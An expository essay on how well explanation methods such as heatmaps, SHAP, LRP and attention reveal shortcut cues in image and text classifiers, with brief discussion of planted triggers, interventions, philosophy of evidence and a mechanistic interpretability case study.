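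| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the median rating of the flawed model was 4 when people saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds. This compares groups, whereas the husky study measured a change from before to after. The paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, Adebayo and colleagues say none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed model conclusively. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

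"Ineffective" is a little strong for the results without a warning. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the rating of the flawed model but not that of the clean one, so they helped somewhat even when people did not know what to look for. Influential pictures lowered both ratings equally, so they did not help people tell the models apart.

Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though. People who had a warning but no explanation gave the flawed model a median rating one point higher than the clean one. If chance can produce a one-point difference in the wrong direction, a one-point difference in the right direction is only modest evidence.

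The husky study had a more favourable result, but the two studies do not really contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their students the snow, included two mistakes that pointed to it, and asked how the classifier told the animals apart. The 200 participants in the other study had to decide whether to recommend a model, which is closer to an auditor's job, and they could have noticed something strange and still chosen a 3.

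### Birds, film reviews and forks

Other planted-cue experiments from these years found that a method's success depends heavily on the cue and the network. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to classify pictures of similar birds that had been labelled at random. They altered the pictures with one label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks reached 95 per cent accuracy, which required them to use the alterations, so nearly all of the attribution score should have fallen on the altered region.

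None of the five methods did this consistently, though SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the picture, SHAP placed an average of 69 per cent of its score there, compared with the 40 per cent expected from randomly scattered scores. The methods also tended to miss cases where a network gave an answer because the watermark was absent, since there was nothing to highlight.

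Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ above 0.5, so that the birds themselves became partly informative. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, then sets a minimum for the cue's share. Take a model with perfect accuracy. It would get 0.5 by guessing, 1 from the cue alone, 1 from the cue and the bird together, and at most $r$ from the bird alone. The rule averages what the cue adds to nothing and what it adds to the bird, so the cue earns at least

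$$\frac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big]$$

The total credit is 0.5, the gain over guessing, and the cue's fraction of it is at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.7$, the cue should therefore receive at least 80 per cent of the score. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, so its scores should fall as $r$ rises, but they did so only when the cue was a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues found much the same in text. In one test, "the" appeared only in positive beer reviews and "a" only in negative ones, and the model learned this with over 97 per cent accuracy. The model used *attention weights*, which set how much each word contributes and which people often read as an explanation. The two articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" by trying their chosen method on models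 that certainly use a known cue before applying it to the real model.

Bastings and colleagues show how specific such a dry run has to be. They compared BERT, a language network widely used at the time, with an LSTM, an older type. They measured precision, the share of the highest-scoring words that were planted. If a shortcut consists of two words and a method ranks only one of them in the top two, its precision on that text is 0.5. The table gives results for short film reviews.

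| Method | Shortcut | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | One word | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Length of the gradient | Two words in a set order | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | One word | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | Two words in a set order | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Neither method is better in general. The length of the gradient works for BERT, and gradient times input works much better for the LSTM on two-word shortcuts. Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision on the one-word shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

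Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image network. Some were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Others were visual styles or everyday objects, such as a fork that made it output "cicada". For the patches, they tested whether 16 attribution methods highlighted the right area. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. Denain and Steinhardt point out that most of the methods did locate the patch approximately. An edge detector can do this too, since a patch usually has more edges than its surroundings. Lettering and logos would also attract an edge detector, so highlights on them should be interpreted with caution.

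The attribution methods had an advantage in this test because the researchers gave them pictures that contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues argue that a person with such pictures could often learn as much by examining how the network handles them. They therefore also tested *feature synthesis*, which needs no picture of the trigger. It searches for an image that makes the network give a particular answer, in the hope that the image will resemble the trigger, such as a fork. These methods did more with less information but still had much room for improvement. Unlike a heatmap, they could in principle suggest a cue that appears in none of the auditor's pictures.

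### Newer methods

The experiments above date from 2016 to 2023 and use fairly small image or text classifiers. More recent work looks for cues among a network's internal features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the features that contribute to a label in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. For each label, the researchers start with one picture that contains a cue, such as graffiti for "freight car", and identify the feature that responds to it. Switching off such features made the network less dependent on the cues and reduced its accuracy only slightly. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a heatmap, but somebody still has to choose a picture with the cue and recognise the feature.

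*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to remove that step. Its method flags a feature if the network relies on it for a label even though the two rarely occur together in unbiased data. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird" without a person inspecting pictures. Earlier researchers had already named both cues, so this result, like SpRAy's rediscovery of the horse tag, checks the method against partly known answers. Two matches do not show how often the method flags a harmless feature or misses a cue. Experiments with planted cues, and clean models for comparison, could measure both rates.

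## How much a highlighted region proves

A bright corner on a horse picture's heatmap proves little if a model that ignores the tag would produce one too. The original case compared the Fisher vector model with one such model, a neural network that differed from it in almost every respect. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Feature salience* by training the same kind of network on the same photographs and changing only how a watermark related to the label.

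### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the informative version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, a logo with lettering, near the top. In the uninformative version, half of each had it. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

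The table gives the average AUC of each kind of network on each kind of test picture. A model that used only the informative watermark would get 0.80.

| Watermark in training | Tested on informative | Tested on uninformative | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the networks had learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label, while networks trained with the uninformative watermark stayed at 0.89.

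The researchers then computed heatmaps for every test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution (an older method that also works backwards through the network) and two variants of LRP. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator of the rule given earlier, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each heatmap they computed the watermark's relative importance:

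$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of a watermark pixel}}{\text{average absolute score of any pixel}}$$

The watermark covers about 12 per cent of the picture, so a value of 2 means that it receives about 24 per cent of the total score. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | None in training |
|---|---|---|---|
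| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

On the same pictures without the watermark, the values lay between 0.99 and 1.24. Even an edge detector gave the watermark 1.79.

The watermark received roughly twice the average score whether or not it had predicted the label in training, and it scored highest in networks that had never seen it. Those networks can't have learned it as a shortcut. Some of their score may still reflect real dependence, since an unfamiliar mark can disturb a network, and these networks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures.

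Across all the networks, whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on *salience*, meaning how much a feature stands out in the picture, and not on what the network has learned. This would also help explain why the planted-cue study of 2022 found heatmaps better at revealing a sharp tag than a blurred background.

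In another experiment, they changed only the colour encoding, training new networks with black stored as 1 and white as 0 instead of the reverse. The shortcut was as strong as before, with AUC falling from 0.92 to 0.78. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now *lowered* the relative importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients also showed this decrease for the networks that had seen the watermark in training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

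This probably happens because several of these methods roughly multiply a pixel's value by its influence on the output. Suppose a model computes $f = 2x$ and a bright pixel has the value $x = 0.9$, so its score is 1.8. In the reversed encoding, the same pixel has the value $x' = 0.1$ and the same model is $f = 2 - 2x'$. The pixel's score is now −0.2, and the constant 2 accounts for the rest of the output. The output is unchanged, but the pixel has lost most of its score. An auditor who used LRP-ε on the reversed pictures could easily have missed a real shortcut.

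A second study used a stronger shortcut. The networks had to tell animals from vehicles, and in the version where lightness predicted the label, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped predicting the label. Four of the five methods still gave lightness a larger share of the score in bright pictures and a smaller share in dark ones, however the networks had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra weight in both dark and bright pictures, but only when lightness had predicted the label, which is what an auditor would want.

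### Reading the 3 per cent

The 3 per cent figure understates how informative the heatmaps were. Clark and colleagues calculated it from watermarked and unwatermarked pictures together. Most of the variation in that pool comes from the large difference between the two kinds of picture, which the networks' training can't explain. An auditor looking at a watermarked picture needs to know how much heatmaps differ among watermarked pictures.

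With LRP-αβ, the values for watermarked cats average 2.11 after informative training and 1.77 after uninformative training. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 in each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random value from the first is higher than a random value from the second roughly 75 per cent of the time. For deconvolution the figure is about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Clark and colleagues write that the methods have "next to no ability" to tell the two kinds of training apart, which is fair for deconvolution on these pictures but too strong for LRP.

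The difference would still be of little use to an auditor with only one model. Suppose she counts the watermark as highlighted when its relative importance is above 1.5. On the same approximation, LRP-αβ would highlight it in 97 per cent of the cat pictures after informative training, 76 per cent after uninformative training and 99 per cent after training without watermarks. A highlighted watermark would then favour informative over uninformative training by a factor of about 1.3, and would not favour it at all over training without watermarks. (These estimates use scores averaged over five networks, and a single network may vary more.)

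The study has other limits. It tested one kind of network, with three convolutional layers. It did not measure how much of the score fell on the cats and dogs, so a watermark with twice the average score may still have scored lower than a cat's face. It also used absolute scores, which discard the direction of a watermark's effect. An informative watermark should push the output consistently towards "dog", while an uninformative one should have no consistent direction.

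### The horse tag reconsidered

In the horse case, the Fisher vector model's heatmap had a bright corner, but the neural network's heatmap for the same picture did not. If salience alone decided what a heatmap highlights, both should have had one. Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps over many pictures, and the network's positive scores were concentrated around the centre, where the horses usually are. This is some evidence that LRP responds to what a model has learned.

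The comparison between the two models is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a different propagation rule for each. The colour experiment shows how much the rule can matter, since the results from LRP-ε and LRP-αβ moved in opposite directions on identical networks and pictures. The neural network also received a smaller, cropped picture, in which the tag was less prominent.

LRP did highlight the tag in a different network trained on the same benchmark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a version of LRP that samples many variants of a network and can show the 5th percentile of the scores for each pixel. A pixel is then bright only if nearly all the variants give it a high score. The tag was bright, and the paper treats this as confirmation of the Clever Hans effect in that network. Agreement among the variants makes a chance highlight unlikely. But if sharp lettering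 gets high scores in any network, all the variants will share the error, so the highlight supports the effect but doesn't confirm it.

The case against the Fisher vector model does not depend on any of this, because editing the pictures changed the model's answers. Clark and colleagues cast doubt on the more general lesson that people draw from the case. For example, *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, published by BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where LRP's developers work, uses the tag to illustrate how explanations can reveal flawed behaviour. The developers do not seem to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues, though they did answer an earlier challenge.

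### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise even though they have nothing to do with what the pictures show.

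Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost at once. Clark and colleagues may therefore have discarded the part of the heatmap that is most sensitive to training. Repeating their measurements with signed scores would show whether they did.

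Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that some heatmaps look like the output of an edge detector, and used a one-layer network to explain why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In a uniform area, the same pattern of units is active throughout, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge show up on the heatmap even if the weights are random.

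The developers of LRP replied in Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They make two main objections.

One concerns the way the test rewards change. It measures the similarity of the heatmaps before and after, and a low similarity counts as a pass. The structural similarity index contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

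where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random dots, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that draws random dots would therefore pass easily, although it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

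The other objection is that a correct heatmap should stay partly the same after randomisation. The network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the layers that keep their weights and $g$ is the layers the experimenter randomises. If $\phi$ ignores a pixel, so does $f$, whatever $g$ is, and the pixel should have a low score both before and after randomisation. This is a good argument when only the upper layers are randomised. It gets weaker as randomisation reaches lower layers, and it can't explain why guided backpropagation gives the same heatmap in a network with no trained layers left.

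*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity-check results depend on the task. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On the same picture, the heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Unlike in Clark and colleagues' study, the heatmaps followed what the networks had learned. But each network's task depended entirely on one object and not at all on the other, whereas the watermark only partly helped with a task that the networks could mostly solve without it.

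### Features that help without predicting the label

A model may use a feature that does not predict the label at all. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, develop an example that Haufe and others published in 2014. Let $z$ be the label, either 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be interference that has nothing to do with it. The model receives two measurements:

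$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

If the interference is also either 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

| Label $z$ | Interference $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The second measurement is useless on its own because it equals 1 in half the cases for each label. The first alone can't determine the label in the two middle rows. Subtracting the second from the first gives the right label every time, so the best model uses both. In the top row, the basic LRP rule gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1. On a heatmap of absolute scores, a third of the total would fall on a measurement that is unrelated to the label on its own.

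A watermark that lies partly across a dog could work in the same way. The network might use the part outside the dog to estimate how much brightness to subtract from the fur under the rest. The heatmap would then highlight the watermark, and the network would in fact be using it, so this is not a false alarm in the sense used so far. But the watermark would not be a cue, and an auditor who tried to correct the network would make it worse.

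Pasting in the watermark can distinguish the two possibilities. A real watermark changes both measurements, so if $\eta$ goes from −1 to 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by 2 and the output $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. If the watermark were a cue, pasting it in would shift the output towards one label. The edit has to be realistic, though, because changing $x_2$ alone would change the output.

Wilming and colleagues prove that several popular methods, including gradients and occlusion tests, assign importance to the suppressor. Occlusion tests measure how much worse a model does without a feature. Binder and colleagues had used one to argue that LRP and guided backpropagation are better than plain gradients, but a method could do well on such a test partly by highlighting suppressors. An alternative, the *pattern*, measures how each input varies with the model's output over a whole collection.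 It scores the suppressor at zero, but Haufe and others designed it for linear models.

SHAP and LRP also failed to rule out suppressors in the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). One of its authors, Klaus-Robert Müller, co-led the team that developed LRP. The paper acknowledges it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice. Suppressors do not seem to be the main influence in the cat and dog experiment. If they were, networks trained with the uninformative watermark should have given it more importance than networks that had never seen it, but they gave it less.

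### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. LRP's conservation rule resembles completeness, but LRP has no baseline, so it does not meet this definition.

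The problem arises in a model whose only feature is the brightness of a pixel, which is 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. Completeness fixes that feature's score at $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Score | Does the output change if brightness moves slightly from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and beyond | 1 | Yes |
| Output rises to 1 by brightness 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | No |
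| Output rises to 1 at brightness 0.5, then falls through 0 at brightness 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Output is always 0 | 0 | No |

The score is no help in answering the question in the last column. The main theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near its present value. For any complete and linear method, there are models of both kinds with the same score. A test that uses only the score therefore satisfies

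$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive result for a model that responds to the feature, and specificity the chance of a negative result for one that does not. Guessing achieves equality, so the test can't beat it.

The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

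Some heatmaps may still be useful despite the theorem, which covers the worst case over all the models a network could represent. Training may rarely produce the problematic ones. The theorem also addresses a somewhat different question from a Clever Hans audit, in which the auditor wants to know what happens when the tag disappears. In the table above, the score measures that exactly if setting the brightness to 0 is a fair way of removing the pixel. When several features interact, it may not, as the capped neuron described earlier shows.

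Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, so the results do not show how well the methods pick out a whole tag.

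Their recommended alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output when the feature rises by up to 0.05. With $n$ random trials, their guaranteed sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five trials give 92 per cent, with no false positives. For ten pixels that may vary together, the paper estimates that roughly 20,000 trials are needed. An auditor who already suspects a particular tag can avoid most of these trials by editing the whole tag at once.

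*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking correlated features, such as a tag and a style of framing that always occur together. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, one on the tag and the other on the framing, so no single ranking can be faithful to both models. A heatmap can still be right about one model, but it can't show what a retrained version would use.

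### From a bright region to a probability

In the invented example given earlier, a highlighted tag raised an auditor's probability that a model relies on it from 20 to 43 per cent. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that heatmaps highlight the tag in 80 per cent of the models that do not rely on it, instead of 30, and still in 90 per cent of those that do. The probability then rises only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 22\%$$

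She then pastes the tag onto other pictures. Suppose this test is positive for 90 per cent of the models that rely on the tag and 5 per cent of those that do not, and that its errors are unrelated to the heatmap's. A positive result multiplies the odds that the model relies on the tag by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and raises the probability to about 84 per cent. Without the heatmap, the same test would have raised it from 20 per cent to about 82, so the heatmap added about two percentage points.

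This is still corroboration, though very weak. In the worst case of Bilodeau's theorem, specificity is no higher than one minus sensitivity, so a positive result multiplies the odds by at most 1 and cannot raise them.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a hypothesis has passed a *severe test* only if the test would very probably have counted against it had it been false. The heatmap in the example would have counted against a false hypothesis 20 per cent of the time, and the insertion test 95 per cent of the time. Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not accept the figure of 22 per cent, but by her criterion the insertion test is also the stronger of the two.

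Her account also shows a weakness specific to unsuspected cues. If an auditor suspects the tag in advance, the heatmap might be dark there and count against the hypothesis. This is much less likely to happen if the auditor looks for any bright region and then names what is in it. Suppose a picture has 20 irrelevant details, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being bright by accident. The chance that at least one is bright is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. A heatmap therefore gives less support to a hypothesis drawn from it than to one stated beforehand. The group that found the horse tag reduced this problem by averaging heatmaps over a sample of pictures, but salience could also make a corner bright in the average.

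### Discovery and justification

In 1938, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished between the *context of discovery*, in which somebody thinks of a hypothesis, and the *context of justification*, in which people establish whether it is true. A hypothesis is no worse for having come from a dream or a lucky guess. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2023) used the distinction to defend using neural networks that nobody understands. He argues that their output can suggest a hypothesis, as long as scientists justify it by other means.

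*Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2022) makes the related argument that explanation methods provide starting points for further research. On this view, a heatmap can often be wrong and still be useful by reducing the work of the search.

Another invented example shows how much cheaper. Suppose a collection has 50 features that might be the cue, and testing each one by editing takes an hour. An auditor who tests them in random order finds the cue after 25.5 hours on average. Now suppose heatmaps highlight ten of the features, and the cue is one of the ten 80 per cent of the time. If she tests those ten first and then the rest, the average is

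$$0.8 \times 5.5 + 0.2 \times (10 + 20.5) = 10.5 \text{ hours}$$

At least nine of the ten highlighted features are irrelevant, but the heatmaps cut the time she needs by more than half. She still has to do the tests, because the heatmaps alone give her no way to choose among the ten features.

This defence does not require the heatmap to reflect what the model has learned. If most cues are tags, logos and lettering, an edge detector might shorten the list just as well. To credit the attribution method, we would need cases where it highlighted a cue that an edge detector would have missed. The padding around the aeroplanes is probably one such case, because the strips were smooth and had few edges.

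## What interventions prove and what a mechanism would add

To confirm that a model depends on a cue, an auditor can erase the cue from a picture, add it to other pictures, swap it between pictures with different labels, retrain the model without it, or change activity inside the network. These interventions are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but each can mislead.

### Editing the picture

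If the "horse" score falls when the auditor paints over the tag, the output depends on something about that corner. But painting over the tag also adds a grey rectangle, which was absent from the training images and may lower the score by itself.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of each ImageNet picture's pixels with the average colour. A network trained on ordinary pictures got 76.68 per cent of clean test pictures right, but only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones. New networks trained on damaged pictures got 63.53 per cent of the damaged test pictures right. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original network must have failed mainly because the pictures were unlike its training data. Erasing a small tag changes a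 picture far less, but a drop in accuracy could still come from the picture being unfamiliar rather than from the tag being gone.

A deletion can also mislead when the model's answer stays the same. Suppose a model answers "horse" if it finds either a tag or a fence, and every tagged picture also has a fence. Erasing only one of them from a tagged picture leaves the other, so the answer doesn't change and the test reveals no dependence. The auditor has to erase both. With ten candidate cues, there are 45 pairs and 120 sets of three to try.

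Adding the tag to a picture of a car avoids much of this doubt, because a clumsy edit alone is unlikely to make the model answer "horse". But a pattern can control a network's answer without being a cue in its training data. In 2017, Tom Brown and others designed a sticker that made an image network answer "toaster" when they placed it next to a banana, although the network had not learned to recognise toasters by such stickers. To claim that a cue explains a model's right answers, an auditor should show that adding the cue produces the label and that removing it from ordinary pictures makes the model stop giving that label.

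An auditor can remove the tag from a horse picture and add it to a car picture in one step, by swapping it with a different piece of lettering from the car picture. Both pictures then have a pasted patch of similar size and sharpness. She can also swap tags between two horse pictures, which leaves the same seams without changing the cue. If the answers change only when she swaps between a horse picture and a car picture, the seams are not responsible. A patch may still carry over other properties of its source picture, such as grain or file compression. Redrawing a whole picture with a generator, as in the COVID-19 study, makes this problem worse.

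### Training again without the cue

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining so that the network is not tested on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Their procedure, *remove and retrain*, deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test picture, then trains a new network from scratch. If accuracy falls sharply, the attribution method found pixels that mattered.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show why the model needs to be retrained after measurements are deleted. Each example had 16 measurements, of which only four carried information about the label. They deleted the measurements in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order had been a good one, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the informative measurements. They conclude that the test gives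 the wrong result without retraining.

Another interpretation is that the original model did depend on the 12 uninformative measurements. All 16 measurements share the same interference, so a model can use those 12 to estimate the interference and subtract it, like the suppressor variables described earlier. Testing the original model without retraining detected this dependence, but retraining hid it because each new model could find another way to subtract the interference.

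The main weakness of retraining as an audit is that it shows what information remains in the data, not what the original model used. The same is true of the networks trained on filtered X-rays to predict race. Even if a new horse classifier does just as well after the developers remove every tag from the training pictures, the old one may still have relied on the tags. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

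Remove and retrain is also a biased way to rank attribution methods. In this test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry a heatmap is. A plausible reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a large missing patch.

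Experimenters can also change activity inside the network, which requires neither pasted patches nor retraining. They can set chosen neurons to zero or use *activation patching*, which copies in the values those neurons take on another input. If the output changes, it depends on those neurons, at least under that change. Only this kind of intervention tests claims about the network's parts, but it has faults of its own, described below.

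### Two networks that pass the same test

Two hypothetical networks label pictures as "horse" or "car". Both learned from a collection in which horse pictures have a website's name in small white letters in the lower left corner. The *letter network* has neurons that respond to the strokes of those letters anywhere in the picture. The *contrast network* has neurons that measure how much neighbouring pixels differ in the lower left corner, and a high value raises its score for "horse".

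An auditor pastes the tag into the corner of a car picture, and both networks change their answer to "horse". She erases the tag from a picture of a horse in fog, and both change to "car". Her edits confirm that both networks depend on the tag, but they don't distinguish one network from the other.

Other pictures would separate them:

| Picture of a car | Letter network | Contrast network |
|---|---|---|
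| Tag in the lower left corner | Horse | Horse |
| Tag in the upper right corner | Horse | Car |
| Gravel in the lower left corner, no tag | Car | Horse |
| Blurred but readable tag in the lower left corner | Horse | Car |
| Tag with its pixels shuffled, in the lower left corner | Car | Horse |

The difference matters once people use the networks. The contrast network will classify cars on gravel drives as horses, and the letter network will do the same with a car with the website's name on its door. Cropping the lower left corner from every picture would fix the contrast network's errors but not the letter network's.

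All the tests in the table are edits to pictures. They improve the auditor's description of the cue, much as the padding experiments changed "repeated border pixels" into "uniform, sky-like areas". They don't identify the neurons involved, and other networks could give the same five answers by different internal steps. To test the account of the letter network, she would find the neurons that respond to letter strokes and set them to zero while the network processes a tagged car. The answer should return to "car". She would then copy their values from a tagged picture into an untagged one, which should make the answer "horse". Neither change should have these effects when made to neurons chosen at random, or to stroke-detecting neurons in the contrast network, if it has any.

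### What counts as a mechanism

In James Woodward's influential account, *Making Things Happen* (2003), X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Covering a suspected cue with a grey rectangle fails this condition if the network reacts to the rectangle itself. Covering it with a patch from another photograph fails if the network reacts to the patch's grain.

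By Woodward's standard, "the tag causes the answer 'horse'" is a true causal claim about both networks. But he also holds that we can use some explanations to answer more questions than others about what would happen if things were different. "The network responds to the tag" lets us answer such questions only for pictures much like those the auditor tested, while "the network responds to fine contrast in the corner" also covers gravel, blur and shuffled pixels.

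In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. In the letter network, the entities are neurons and the connections between them, and their activities include detecting strokes and raising the "horse" score. Someone who knows only that the network "detects the tag" has what these philosophers call a sketch, an account of a mechanism with parts missing.

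Craver later proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and setting off that behaviour should change the part. In the letter network, silencing the stroke neurons should stop the tag from producing "horse", and showing the network a tag should activate those neurons. Pfungst had no comparable test for Hans's eye and brain.

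### A mechanism worked out: addition on a clock

Researchers have met this standard fairly well in a few small networks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda and others, 2023) studied a one-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 113, keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

A clock face works the same way modulo 12. Seven hours is an angle of 210 degrees and eight hours is 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn and 90 degrees more, so the hand stops at 3. The network also adds angles. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. To add $a$ and $b$, the network does the following:

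1. It represents each number by a point on a circle, with $a$ at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ at $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. It combines these values to get the angle of the sum, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is right.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too large would score about −2.

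The evidence comes from inside the network. Its representations of the numbers consist almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. The weights from its neurons to its outputs match the sines and cosines that the third step requires, and products of sines and cosines at a single frequency describe the activity of most neurons well. Nanda and others also found that removing the five frequencies from the network's activity ruined its answers, while removing everything else did little harm. The account could have failed any of these tests. It is still an approximation, especially of how the neurons carry out the multiplication in the second step.

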